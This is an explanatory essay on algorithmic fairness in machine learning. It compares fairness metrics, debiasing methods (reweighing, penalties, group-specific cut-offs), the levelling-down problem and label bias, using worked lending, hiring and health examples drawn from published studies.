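
The other assumption, *we're all equal*, is that groups are alike in the construct space. Under this assumption, any difference in their scores comes from *structural bias*, meaning that measurement distorts one group's scores more than another's. A decision free of discrimination would then select the groups at similar rates, so this view supports demographic parity.

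*Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) uses arrest records to illustrate the problem. If two groups have different arrest rates, the records may accurately reflect different rates of reoffending, or the groups may reoffend equally often and the records may contain label bias. The true reoffense rates are usually impossible to measure, so the data can't show which explanation is right.

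*Towards Equalised Odds as Fairness Metric in Academic Performance Prediction* (2022) points out that the two worldviews contradict each other when recorded outcomes differ between groups. If the groups were alike and the records accurate, the recorded outcomes would not differ. Under one worldview, the lender's 30-point gap in default rates is a fact about the applicants, and under the other, all of it is an error in the record. The truth could easily lie somewhere between, and outside evidence sometimes helps show where. For instance, researchers could tell that healthcare costs understated Black patients' needs because they also had data on how ill the patients were.

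A later version of the paper, *The (Im)possibility of Fairness*, states that "Every automated system encodes a value judgment." It argues that accepting training data as given implies that the data contain no structural bias and that replicating them would be just. A lender could accept the first claim and reject the second. Its records might accurately show who defaults, yet the defaults might result from decades of pay discrimination. The handbook allows for this case by listing two possible grounds for demographic parity, that everybody *is* equal and that everybody *should be*.

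### Preserving or transforming bias

The second ground is closer to the concerns of Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*. They call a fairness metric *bias-preserving* if a model that predicted every recorded outcome correctly would always satisfy it, and *bias-transforming* if such a model might not.

A perfect version of the lender's model would flag 50% of group *a* and 20% of group *b*. Because it would make no errors, it would satisfy equalized odds and predictive parity, but it would violate demographic parity. The first two criteria are therefore bias-preserving and the third is bias-transforming. Wachter and colleagues classify 13 of the 20 metrics in a 2018 review as bias-preserving, although two of these qualify only if perfect prediction is possible without using the protected attribute. By the same test, every criterion that a user who trusts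 the labels can reach in the fairness tree is bias-preserving, so a model that reproduced the records exactly would pass no matter how that user answered the later questions.

They object to bias-preserving metrics on the grounds that the status quo is not neutral. The records contain past decisions and their effects. For example, if an employer trains a model on records of which recruits passed probation, some of the failures may reflect a hostile workplace. A bias-preserving metric does not distinguish between reasons for past inequality, so an employer who relies on it has in effect decided that the existing pattern is acceptable. That may be the right decision, but the employer should have to justify it.

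Their main example is the algorithm that set A-level grades in England in 2020, when the pandemic prevented exams. It adjusted students' grades to match their school's past results, so an excellent student at a school with poor results could get a lower grade than she deserved. Grades tended to rise at small private schools and fall at large state schools, which had historically taught more students from ethnic minorities. Wachter and colleagues observe that the algorithm reproduced past results, as it was designed to do.

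They offer developers a checklist of four questions:

1. Is the metric only for diagnosing disparities, rather than for making decisions about individuals? If so, either kind will do.
2. Is the decision in an area with unacceptable historical inequality? Developers should assume that it is unless they can show otherwise. If it is not, or if a court has found the inequality justified, either kind will do.
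3. Does the law there pursue only *formal equality*, meaning the same treatment for everyone? If so, either kind will do.
4. Does the law pursue *substantive equality*, which also means removing the obstacles that hold some groups back? If so, use a bias-transforming metric.

The checklist's second question has developers start by suspecting the records, whereas the default in Amsterdam's handbook is to trust them. The answer to the fourth question depends on how one reads the law, and Wachter and colleagues read EU law as aiming at substantive equality.

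Bias-transforming metrics are also easier to check in practice. A lender can see immediately whether it approves each group at the same rate, but Wachter and colleagues note that the lender might have to lend to applicants at random to check equalized odds after deployment.

They don't claim that bias-transforming metrics are always beneficial, and they warn that blindly enforcing demographic parity in lending could bankrupt people in the group it was supposed to help. One alternative is *conditional demographic parity*, which requires equal approval rates only among people who share a chosen characteristic, such as a salary above a certain level. Someone has to choose that characteristic, and a developer could pick one that makes the system look good. If group *a*'s low salaries result from discrimination, comparing people within salary bands hides that discrimination.

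The checklist also works better for hiring and lending than for some other uses. An EU hospital that followed it literally would choose a bias-transforming metric for a diagnostic test, because Wachter and colleagues include healthcare among the areas with a history of inequality. But if a disease is more common in one group, a perfect test would violate demographic parity, and nobody would want to make the test less accurate to satisfy it. Wachter and colleagues accept bias-preserving metrics where existing differences are acceptable, so the choice of metric depends on whether the hospital applies that exception.

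### Objections to trees and checklists

A decision tree can make a political choice look technical. In the fraud example, the answer to "Do you trust the labels?" decides whether a history of unequal inspections counts against the model. But the question sounds like one about data quality, and a data scientist could answer it alone in a minute. Wachter and colleagues complain that fairness research tends to leave political decisions to developers, yet their own checklist includes a yes-or-no question about whether historical inequality is "unacceptable".

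The tree still has advantages over taking a metric straight from a software library, where a developer makes the same choices without noticing them. Its written answers also give other people something to challenge. The City of Amsterdam also tells its staff to discuss what fairness means with decision-makers and a representative sample of the people affected, and to show them simulated results. The tree's usefulness depends largely on whether that discussion takes place and whether it can change the answers.

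People also disagree about the context itself. An official may see a fraud inspection as a routine check while the family being inspected sees it as a punishment, so they would follow different branches of the tree. People may also want more than one definition for a single use. In *I think this is fair* (2025), participants chose metrics for the features in a credit case, and at least 20 of them used more than one metric. They chose counterfactual fairness most often, 31 times, compared with 28 times for a definition of their own and 20 times for equal opportunity, which means equal recall. AI experts more often pick group metrics that are easier to implement, such as demographic parity. These results are hard to reconcile with the handbook's claim that demographic parity is the closest to how people ordinarily understand fairness, although a single credit case is weak evidence of people's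 views in general.

A deeper objection, from structural accounts of fairness, is that the injustice lies in the social arrangements around a model and no metric captures it. The fairness criteria for the lender all compare what happens to applicants when they apply. None of them explains why half of group *a* would default, and the lender could satisfy any of them without improving anyone's wages or schooling. After the outcry over A-level grades, the authorities raised students' marks in line with their teachers' predictions, but the schools remained as unequal as before.

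Ferrara (2026) makes a narrower version of this objection in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*. Standard metrics treat people as isolated cases, whereas many systems distribute opportunities through networks and rankings. A navigation system, for instance, might improve traffic across a city while steering customers away from shops in certain neighbourhoods. This can happen even if every prediction about an individual is correct, so comparing error rates would not reveal it. Ferrara proposes redesigning how such systems distribute opportunities, which still requires measurement.

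The structural objection is convincing as a warning against treating a good score on a metric as proof of justice. It is less helpful to a lender that must decide on applications before anyone has reformed wages or schools. That lender can still use a metric to check whether its own decisions add to the inequality.

### How practitioners choose now

Some developers may never choose between fairness metrics. Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025), in *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, interviewed 26 practitioners whose projects spanned 23 countries. Some participants at first confused fairness with accuracy, and participants reported problems such as unclear definitions of fairness and limited support for metrics. Teams often put fairness behind model performance, deadlines and missing features. The sample is small and most participants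 had five years' experience or less, so practice may differ elsewhere. But if these teams are typical, failing to ask the questions in decision trees may be a bigger problem than misusing the trees.

Written guidance is often vague about metrics too. *A Gray Literature Study on Fairness Requirements in AI-enabled Software Engineering* (Nguyen, Boufaied and de Souza Santos, 2025) reviewed 65 documents from outside academic publishing, such as reports and technical articles. It found 18 passages that defined fairness as non-discrimination or equal treatment and another 18 that made it depend on ethics and context. Only eight defined it by statistical criteria such as equal selection rates or equal true positive rates. A developer told only to avoid discrimination could justify almost any metric in the fairness tree.

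*A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (Nepomuceno and Petrillo, 2025) examined 95 studies and found that most concentrated on methods and algorithms, especially for group fairness, with little involvement from industry. According to *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), two well-known interview studies of practitioners described what they needed but didn't help them select a metric. A later framework by Smith and colleagues tries to help with that choice, but only identifies a suitable category of metrics.

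## What do the debiasing methods do, and who bears the cost?

Once an organisation has picked a measure of fairness, it has to change the system to improve the system's score on it. The simplest change is to delete the protected attribute, such as sex, so that the model can't use it to apply one rule to men and another to women. But other features often reveal the attribute, and deleting it can leave the disadvantaged group worse off than before.

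### Deleting the protected attribute

Reid and O'Callaghan, in *Ignorance isn't bliss*, use simulated hiring data to show how this can happen. Women made up about a third of the applicants, and many suitable women had less experience than suitable men, as might happen if they had taken time off to raise children. A model that used both experience and gender matched past hiring decisions 77% of the time, and 27% of the people it selected were women. Deleting gender lowered accuracy to 74% and women's share of those selected to 17%.

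Experience was a proxy for gender, so the model without gender data still favoured men. The original model had partly corrected for this by giving a man a lower score than a woman with the same experience. Without gender data, the model could no longer distinguish a suitable woman with a short career from a less suitable man with an equally short one. Reid and O'Callaghan built their data to illustrate the problem, and they note that in other cases deletion may make outcomes more equal.

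In *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023), Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues found a similar problem in data on 18,000 people from a US health survey. They estimated each person's risk of diabetes from age and body mass index, with and without race and ethnicity, and assumed that screening is worthwhile above a risk of 1.5%. The model without race estimated a risk of 1.15% for a 30-year-old Asian patient with a body mass index of 21.5, but close to 2% of Asian patients with that risk score had diabetes. It estimated a risk of 1.9% for a 40-year-old white patient with an index of 20.5, but the true figure for such patients was 1.3%.

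Using this model would have left unscreened nearly 14% of Asian patients who could expect to benefit from screening. It would also have sent about 9% of white patients for a test likely to do them more harm than good. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues accept that a hospital may have good reasons to leave race out, such as discouraging the belief that race determines biology. Patients in every group would then receive less accurate care.

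Deletion works best when the outcome doesn't really depend on the protected attribute and the other features reveal little about it. If past assessors marked women down, and nothing else in the files shows who is a woman, a model trained without gender can't learn to mark women down in particular. *No evaluation without fair representation* (Legast, Calders and Fouss, 2026) found that deletion was often among the best methods in tests on data of roughly this kind.

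An organisation that keeps a sensitive attribute out of its model still needs it to check the results. Danesi, Frigerio and colleagues (2026), in *Variable Selection in the Context of AI Fairness*, recommend training first on all potentially relevant variables, including sensitive ones, to avoid missing patterns specific to minority groups. They support this with a theoretical argument rather than an experiment.

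### Before training: reweighing

*Reweighing* keeps every record but changes how much each one counts in training. The weight depends on the person's group and recorded outcome:

weight = P(group) × P(outcome) / P(group, outcome)

The top of the fraction is the share of records that would combine this group and this outcome if the two were unrelated. The bottom is the share that actually does. Suppose an employer has records on 50 men, 30 of whom got a favourable outcome, and 50 women, 10 of whom did:

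| | Records | Expected if unrelated | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, favourable | 30 | 20 | 0.67 | 20 |
| Men, unfavourable | 20 | 30 | 1.5 | 30 |
| Women, favourable | 10 | 20 | 2.0 | 20 |
| Women, unfavourable | 40 | 30 | 0.75 | 30 |

For men with a favourable outcome, for example, the weight is 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.3, or 0.67. After weighting, both groups have the original overall favourable rate of 40%, so gender alone no longer helps to predict the outcome. The model may still select men more often if other features, such as experience, favour them.

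The weights add no new information. Ten women's records now count as twenty, so if those ten women were unusual, the model will learn more from their peculiarities. Amsterdam used a form of reweighting in its welfare-fraud model.

A more drastic method, *massaging*, changes the recorded outcomes of people close to the borderline. In this example it would switch ten men from favourable to unfavourable and ten women from unfavourable to favourable, which would also give both groups a rate of 40%. If the original records were correct, 20 of the 100 would then be wrong.

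### During training: a penalty or constraint

A learning algorithm normally looks for the rule with the smallest prediction error. A developer can instead have it minimize:

prediction error + λ × gap between groups

The gap can be in selection rates, error rates or any other measure the developer chooses, and λ (lambda) sets how much weight it gets. Suppose one rule has an error of 20% and a gap of 15 points, and another has an error of 22% and a gap of 5 points. With λ at 0.1, the error plus λ times the gap is 0.215 for the first rule and 0.225 for the second, so the algorithm picks the first. With λ at 0.5, the totals are 0.275 and 0.245, so it picks the second. The choice switches at λ = 0.2, where the developer would give up one point of accuracy to close the gap by five points. A constraint works similarly, but the developer sets the largest acceptable gap and the algorithm minimizes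 the error within that limit.

Legast and colleagues did not test these methods because earlier work had found that models optimized for both accuracy and a fairness measure may select the weakest members of a minority group, even when stronger members are available.

### After training: separate cut-offs

The third kind of method leaves the model alone and gives each group its own cut-off. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues worked out what this would mean for diabetes screening, using risk scores that take race into account:

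| | Cut-off, Asian patients | Cut-off, white patients | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cut-off for all | 1.5% | 1.5% | 93% of Asian and 76% of white patients screened |
| Equal screening rates | about 2.5% | about 1% | about 85% of each group screened |
| Equal false negative rates | 2.5% | 0.9% | 0.7% of diabetes cases missed in each group |

Under either kind of equality, Asian patients with a risk between 1.5% and 2.5% lose a test they could expect to benefit from, and white patients with a risk between about 1% and 1.5% get a test they would probably be better off without. Some white patients with diabetes do gain, because the lower cut-off misses 0.7% of them, compared with 1.7% for the single cut-off. But Chohlas-Wood and colleagues judge that these gains don't justify the extra testing, because a test's benefits only match its costs once a patient's risk reaches 1.5%.

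That argument assumes that the same cut-off is right for everyone. A cut-off reflects a judgement about how bad each kind of mistake is. A lender that refuses applicants with a default risk above 20% in effect treats a default as four times as bad as a wrongful refusal, because 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1. If it sets the cut-off for women at 25%, it treats a default by a woman as only three times as bad as wrongly refusing her. *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart’s Law?* (2022) argues that such a difference can be justified where past injustice has raised women's default rate, since women could reasonably object to a system that reproduces their disadvantage. This does not settle whether separate cut-offs are legal.

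The lender can equalize one error rate by setting a separate cut-off for each group. Equalized odds requires two equal rates, which can mean making some decisions at random. Suppose the lender's score misclassifies 10% of good payers and 10% of defaulters in group *a*, but 20% of each in group *b*. If no cut-off brings both of group *b*'s error rates down to 10%, the lender can only equalize the rates by doing worse in group *a*. It could decide a randomly chosen quarter of group *a*'s applications by tossing a coin, which is wrong half the time. Both error rates in group *a* would then be 0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 50% = 20%, the same as in group *b*.

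Cruz and Hardt (2023) point out in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* that exact equality may make decisions less accurate than they could be for every group but one. In one example, allowing a difference of five percentage points removes the need for random decisions.

### Methods for language models

A chatbot usually has no single score or cut-off, but developers can intervene at similar points. Before training, they can balance the text, for instance by adding a copy of each sentence about a male engineer with a woman in his place. After the main training, they can *fine-tune* the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as answers that avoid stereotypes. When the model is in use, they can instruct it, for example, not to assume a person's sex from their job.

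An instruction is easy to add and withdraw, but a model may follow it in one conversation and not in the next. Fine-tuning affects every use of the model, and it may weaken *difference awareness*, the ability to treat groups differently where the facts or the context call for it. Balancing the text requires someone to decide what counts as balanced, such as whether half of the engineers in it should be women or the same proportion as in the actual workforce.

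### Which method works best?

Cruz and Hardt ran one of the largest comparisons of fairness methods for models that make decisions about people. They used five sets of US census data and one health survey, and aimed to equalize error rates between racial groups. They paired four ordinary kinds of model with five fairness methods, then trained 50 versions of each of the 20 combinations, with different settings, for each of 11 test scenarios. This produced about 11,000 models.

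A method can look good because someone applied it to a better model. To allow for this, Cruz and Hardt took the scores from each debiased model and reset the cut-offs for maximum accuracy, ignoring fairness. This step, which they call *unprocessing*, shows how good the underlying scores are. They then took the model with the most accurate scores and set separate cut-offs for each group, allowing gaps of different sizes between groups.

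In every scenario, separate cut-offs matched or beat all the other methods, within the margin of error. The methods that altered the data before training did poorly, and one, which re-encodes the records to hide group membership, lost a lot of accuracy. Methods that intervened during training did better, but one took about ten times as long to train as an ordinary model.

In three of the five sets of census data, though, the most accurate scores came from a model trained with a fairness method. Cruz and Hardt suggest that such methods may sometimes benefit from the extra computation they use. The gap in error rates also varied with the number of groups. When predicting income, the most accurate model had a gap of 38 percentage points across four racial groups, but 16 points when the data included only Black and white people.

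These results apply to equalized odds and to data in tables. Cruz and Hardt did not test images or text, and they treated the recorded outcomes as correct. Legast and colleagues tested what happens when the records are wrong. They started with data on Portuguese school pupils and online students at the Open University, in which male and female students did about equally well. They treated this data as fair, then added known kinds and amounts of bias to the training records, with male students as the disadvantaged group. They tested the models on both the original and the biased data.

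The researchers created label bias by lowering the male students' marks before applying the pass mark. They also created several kinds of *selection bias*, in which the records omit some people more than others. In one version, weaker male students were more likely to be missing. This resembles a male-dominated field where women apply for jobs only if they are highly qualified. In another version, successful male students and unsuccessful female students were missing.

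Label bias did the most damage. Selection bias often had little effect when there was plenty of data and the features were informative. No method worked best for everything:

- Reweighing dealt well with selection bias. It usually helped with label bias too, but other methods did better.
- The best method for moderate or severe label bias switched the model's least confident decisions until the groups had similar selection rates. With selection bias, it often made the model less fair.
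- Massaging helped somewhat with label bias but did badly with selection bias. When weaker male students were missing, the records already overstated how well male students did, and massaging exaggerated this further.
- Methods that aimed for equal error rates kept some of the bias, because they measured errors against biased records.

Testing these methods on biased records, as is usual, could have led a developer to choose badly. When Legast and colleagues did this for the online science course, the two methods that did best against label bias seemed poor. Massaging, deletion and a method for equalized odds seemed good on those records but lost a lot of accuracy on the fair data. Deletion may have failed because men made up 82% of the students, so a model without data on sex applied most of the penalty to everybody.

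Cruz and Hardt's findings support separate cut-offs when a developer can trust the recorded outcomes. Legast and colleagues show why the ranking of methods may change when the developer can't. The two studies don't contradict each other, because Legast and colleagues used an equalized-odds program that changed yes-or-no predictions at random, while Cruz and Hardt set cut-offs on the full scores.

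### When does fairness cost accuracy?

Whether a fairer model is less accurate depends partly on what counts as accurate, though fairness researchers often assume that fairness must reduce accuracy. Suppose 100 women apply for jobs and 50 of them would do well, but biased assessors rate only 30 of those 50, and none of the other 50, as suitable. A model that copies the assessors matches their records perfectly but wrongly rejects 20 women, so its real accuracy is 80%. A model that picks all 50 is right about every applicant, but it disagrees with the records on those 20 women. Anyone who tests both models against the records will therefore conclude that fairness lowers accuracy by 20 percentage points.

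Legast and colleagues found no trade-off between fairness and accuracy when they tested models on the fair data, and several methods improved both. This result depends on their assumption that the groups are alike in the fair world. If the groups' real outcomes differ, equal selection rates reduce accuracy. When the lender in the earlier example approved an extra 180 people in group *a* to reach demographic parity, the share of that group it judged correctly fell from 80% to 69%.

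Equalizing error rates can also reduce accuracy when the records are correct, as the coin tosses show. But some improvements avoid this loss. For instance, the smile detector that improved with more photographs of women need not have become worse for men.

Sometimes fairness means giving up something other than accuracy. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues imagine a city with $10,000 to spend on rides to court for 5,000 Black and 5,000 white residents. People who miss a court date risk arrest and jail. Black residents live farther from the courthouse on average, so their rides cost more. If the city tries to get as many people to court as possible, 730 more people appear and about 30% of the rides go to Black residents. If it gives half of the rides to Black residents, 710 more appear. Predictions are equally good in both cases, but the second policy results in 20 more missed court dates. Chohlas-Wood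 and colleagues don't think either choice is the correct one.

### Levelling down

A debiasing method can also close a gap by making things worse for one group without helping the other. Suppose a screening test detects 90% of cases of a disease in group *a* and 80% in group *b*. A hospital could equalize the rates by raising the cut-off in group *a* until the test detects only 80% of cases there as well. For every 1,000 people in group *a* who have the disease, the test would miss another 100, and nobody in group *b* would be better off.

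Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell argue that this *levelling down* is a common failing of fairness methods. The measured gap shrinks by the same amount whether detection falls in group *a* or rises in group *b*. An algorithm that also tries to keep overall accuracy high will make whichever change reduces accuracy less, and if group *a* is small, that may well be worsening detection in group *a*.

They propose *levelling up*, which means setting a minimum standard for every group instead of requiring equality. The hospital could require the test to detect at least 85% of cases in each group. Group *a* would keep its 90%, and a lower cut-off in group *b* would find another 50 of every 1,000 cases. More healthy people in group *b* would get a false alarm, and whoever pays for follow-up tests would have to pay for more of them.

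Developers can already do this with *OxonFair* (2024), a free toolkit that can, for example, require a model to find at least 70% of true cases in every group. It can also prevent changes that lower any group's selection rate. If a developer changes only the cut-offs, the second constraint rules out levelling down, because selecting more people from a group can't reduce the share of its true cases that the model finds.

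There are other ways to avoid levelling down. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* suggests combining equality with a baseline for each group, but under its proposal no group may end up better off than it would have been without any fairness rule. *Minimax* training reduces the error of whichever group has the highest error, rather than the gap between groups. According to *M²FGB* (2025), which presents one such method, a minimax solution never harms a better-off group unless the worse-off group gains, at least for convex problems, a mathematically simple class.

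Someone still has to choose what a minimum standard measures and how high to set it. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) points out that the standard could apply to selection rates or to the share of true cases found. In the screening test, the hospital could meet a minimum selection rate by recalling more healthy people. Its 85% minimum for detection would also allow rates of 99% in one group and 85% in the other, which the second group might reasonably consider unfair.

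Levelling up may also be impossible when places are limited. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) distinguishes levelling down that a fairness method causes needlessly from levelling down that scarcity makes unavoidable. Suppose 100 people in each of two groups need follow-up care, and a clinic has 170 places. It gives 90 to group *a* and 80 to group *b*. To give each group 85, it has to move five places from group *a* to group *b*. Five people in group *a* then lose care they need, but five in group *b* gain it.

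### The egalitarian reply

Philosophers have long used levelling down as an objection to egalitarianism. The objection is that if equality is good in itself, the hospital that detects fewer cases in group *a* has improved things in one respect, although it has helped nobody. Most egalitarians reply that they also value how well people do, so they can say that the hospital's change makes things more equal but worse overall.

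Gustafsson (2020), in *The Levelling-Down Objection and the Additive Measure of the Badness of Inequality*, argues that the objection still severely limits how much inequality can matter in itself if its badness is measured additively. As a simplified illustration, suppose the value of a result is the sum of the two detection rates minus *w* times the gap between them. Before levelling down, the value is 170 − 10*w*, and afterwards it is 160. Levelling down is therefore an improvement overall if *w* is greater than 1, so an egalitarian who wants to avoid that conclusion has to keep *w* at 1 or below. If the theory adds up the gaps between every pair of people, the limit for a population of *n* people is 1/(*n* − 1), which is close to zero for a large population.

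Another reply is that equality matters because of how institutions ought to treat people, not because equal results are good in themselves. If the hospital developed its test mainly on patients from group *a*, group *b* can complain that it was neglected. Missing more cases in group *a* does not address that complaint, so this view gives no reason to welcome the change.

Levelling down is also less objectionable when the better-off group has an advantage it shouldn't have. If a tax office overlooks evasion in group *a* but pursues it in group *b*, ending the leniency makes people in group *a* worse off and may help nobody in group *b*, yet few people would call it a mistake. People in group *a* were not entitled to escape the rules, whereas patients are entitled to an accurate diagnosis.

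## Can a system pass fairness tests and still be unfair?

A system can pass the common fairness tests and still treat people unfairly, because most of these tests rely on *observational* metrics. An observational metric uses only recorded attributes, features, predictions and outcomes, not how they arose. Demographic parity, equalized odds, predictive parity and calibration are all observational. These metrics can be misleading when the records are wrong or leave people out, and even accurate records may fit both a fair and an unfair explanation.

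### When the records are wrong

Suppose a town has two groups of 1,000 people, and 200 people in each group commit an offence. The police record all 200 offenders in group *a* but only 100 in group *b*. A model then learns to predict the police records perfectly:

| | Group *a* | Group *b* |
|---|---|---|
| Actual offenders | 200 | 200 |
| Recorded offenders | 200 | 100 |
| Flagged by the model | 200 | 100 |
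| False negative rate according to the records | 0% | 0% |
| True false negative rate | 0% | 50% |

Judged against the records, the model makes no mistakes, so it satisfies equalized odds, predictive parity and calibration. But it flags group *b*'s actual offenders half as often as group *a*'s. If a flag leads to punishment, offenders in group *a* are punished more often for the same conduct. If the 200 people were patients and a flag led to treatment, half of the sick people in group *b* would go untreated.

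A better model can fail the same tests. If a model flagged exactly the 200 actual offenders in each group, 100 of the 900 people in group *b* with no recorded offence would count as false positives. The measured false positive rate would be 11% in group *b* and 0% in group *a*, and an auditor who trusted the records would reject the model.

Demographic parity does reveal a gap in the original model, which flags 20% of group *a* and 10% of group *b*. But the gap would be the same if group *b* really had half as many offenders. Hinnefeld, Cooman and colleagues (2018) studied this problem in *Evaluating Fairness Metrics in the Presence of Dataset Bias* by adding known biases to data on about 130,000 people and calculating six metrics. None of the metrics could separate bias from a real difference between the groups. When the groups' true rates were equal, all six correctly showed the least bias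 in the unaltered data. When the true rates differed, all six indicated substantial bias even in the unaltered data, and most barely changed when the researchers added label bias.

Label bias can also lead developers to choose the wrong features. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, imagine two people with the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. It takes fewer offences to accumulate that many arrests there, so this person has probably offended less. A model that uses neighbourhood to predict arrests will still give them a higher score, because the police are more likely to arrest them again. Adding neighbourhood therefore improves the model's predictions of arrests but can make its predictions of crime worse.

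The researchers prove that a developer should usually leave out a feature if, among people who are alike on the other features, it is associated with more arrests but less crime, or the reverse. A developer can check how the feature relates to arrests, but usually has to assume how it relates to crime. When the researchers applied this idea to 25,918 felony cases, they had to simulate offending because nobody had recorded it.

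### Health costs and health needs

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues could measure the label bias in the health algorithm described earlier directly, because they had data on both the cost of patients' care and how ill the patients were. Their main sample included 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The algorithm did not use race, and it predicted costs about equally well for both groups. In the top 5% of risk scores, average costs the following year were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients.

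An auditor who checked only costs would have found the scores well calibrated. But at the score that automatically qualified patients for the extra-care programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so a model that predicted cost accurately would understate Black patients' needs. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional validity check would have cleared the model, because cost is a reliable and well-measured indicator of how much care people use.

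The 46.5% estimate given earlier for Black patients' share of the extra help comes from a simulation. The researchers replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. They also worked with the algorithm's manufacturer to test a correction on its data from 3.7 million patients. With the original algorithm, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the model instead predicted a combination of health and cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

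The choice of outcome affected accuracy much less than it affected who got help. In another experiment, Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk 3% when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when a different model predicted chronic conditions. The patients the cost model selected accounted for 16.5% of all costs, compared with 12.1% for those the chronic-conditions model selected. Doctors, who made most of the enrolment decisions, corrected only a little of the bias. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% that random selection among patients with similar scores would have produced.

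Few organisations have such good data on the outcome they really care about, but they may not need much data to find a biased outcome. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method for comparing possible outcomes and reports that 1,024 patients were enough to identify the least biased one in this case.

### Two explanations for the same records

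Even correct outcomes may not show whether a system is fair. When Hardt and colleagues proposed equalized odds, they also proved that two very different situations can produce identical data. Their proof uses continuous scores, but a lender with three possible scores illustrates the idea. The numbers are invented:

| Group | Predicted risk of default | Applicants | Would default | Would repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
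| *a* | 90% | 500 | 450 | 50 |
| *a* | 50% | 300 | 150 | 150 |
| *b* | 50% | 300 | 150 | 150 |
| *b* | 10% | 500 | 50 | 450 |

One explanation is that the lender profiles people by group. It looks at whether applicants have recently missed a bill. In both groups, three-quarters of future defaulters have missed one, compared with a quarter of good payers. But more people in group *a* default, so the lender can predict better by raising the score of everyone in that group. An applicant who has missed a bill then gets a score of 90% in group *a* and 50% in group *b*.

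The other explanation is that the lender looks only at income, so two applicants with the same income always get the same score. In both groups, 90% of people with low incomes default, as do 50% of those with middle incomes and 10% of those with high incomes. Group *a* has 500 people with low incomes and 300 with middle incomes, while group *b* has 300 with middle incomes and 500 with high incomes.

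Many people would call the profiling lender unfair and the income-based lender fair, or at least less unfair. But any metric that uses only group, score and outcome must give both lenders the same result. For example, if both refuse everyone with a risk of 50% or more, each wrongly refuses all 200 good payers in group *a* and 150 of the 600 in group *b*.

Equalized odds also requires the same correction from both lenders. Each must refuse the 500 people in group *a* at 90% and the 300 people in group *b* at 50%, and approve everyone else. Both error rates are then 25% in each group. The profiling lender must therefore ignore group membership and judge everyone by their bills. The income-based lender must refuse middle-income people from group *b* while approving people from group *a* with the same income and risk. Hardt and colleagues call this a form of "corrective discrimination".

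Recording more features doesn't necessarily help. Suppose the file lists both bills and income, and the people who have missed a bill are exactly those with low incomes in group *a* and those with middle incomes in group *b*. Either explanation could still be true. To choose between them, someone has to know what causes people to default.

Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, express the difference with a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. They call a variable *resolving* if the protected attribute influences it in a way one accepts as non-discriminatory. Their example is graduate admissions at Berkeley, where women had a lower overall admission rate than men because they applied to more competitive departments. When adjusted for department, women's admission rate was slightly higher than men's. If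 department choice is a resolving variable, the overall gap is not evidence of discrimination by the university.

A prediction shows *unresolved discrimination* if the protected attribute affects it by a route that no resolving variable blocks. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that no observational criterion can determine in general whether this is happening, even for the most accurate predictor possible. The data can sometimes identify the right explanation under a standard assumption that rules out exact coincidences, such as two influences cancelling out. But Kilbertus and colleagues argue that violations of this assumption arise naturally when people design predictors, because a designer may deliberately make two influences cancel.

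### Equal error rates with unequal standards

The income-based lender's error rates also don't reliably show whether it holds both groups to the same standard. When it refuses everyone with a risk of 50% or more, its false positive rate is 100% in group *a* and 25% in group *b*. When it holds group *b* to a stricter standard than group *a*, the rate is 25% in both.

Economists and statisticians call this the problem of *infra-marginality*. Whether a lender applies the same standard to everyone depends on how it treats people at the margin, whose risk is close to the cut-off. An error rate also includes people far from the margin, so it depends on how risk is distributed within each group. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) found that risk was distributed differently among Black and white defendants in the COMPAS data. About 21% of Black defendants and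 12% of white defendants had been rearrested for a violent offence, so a judge who applied one cut-off to everyone should expect unequal error rates.

"The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness" argues that it is often better to estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and then treat people with similar risks alike. This can mean using a protected attribute such as gender. Fewer than half of women with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60% of men with the same score. A court that treated these scores as equivalent would detain some women who were less risky than men it released.

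Corbett-Davies and Goel's approach depends on good estimates of risk. If arrests overstate offending in one group, people with the same measured risk have different actual risks. They accept that this problem has no easy solution, and suggest predicting arrests for violent offences, which researchers believe are less prone to such errors.

They also show how a bank could discriminate with calibrated scores. It could score applicants only by neighbourhood, ignoring income and credit history, and so refuse creditworthy minority applicants who live in risky areas. The scores would still be calibrated if majority and minority applicants defaulted equally often within each neighbourhood, and the bank could even apply the same cut-off to everyone.

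### People missing from the records

Lenders learn whether someone repays only if they approve the loan, so they usually test a model on people whom an earlier lender chose. *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* (2018) points out that a policy is fair only if it is fair to the population it is applied to. Suppose loan officers used to turn away many good payers from group *b* because they had short credit histories, and a model trained on past loans does badly for such people:

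| | Group *a* | Group *b* |
|---|---|---|
| Good payers approved in the past | 400 | 400 |
| Of these, refused by the model | 40 | 40 |
| Good payers turned away in the past | 100 | 400 |
| Of these, refused by the model | 30 | 200 |
| Wrongful refusals the lender can measure | 10% | 10% |
| Wrongful refusals among all good payers | 14% | 30% |

The lender's records show equal rates, although the model wrongly refuses good payers in group *b* more than twice as often.

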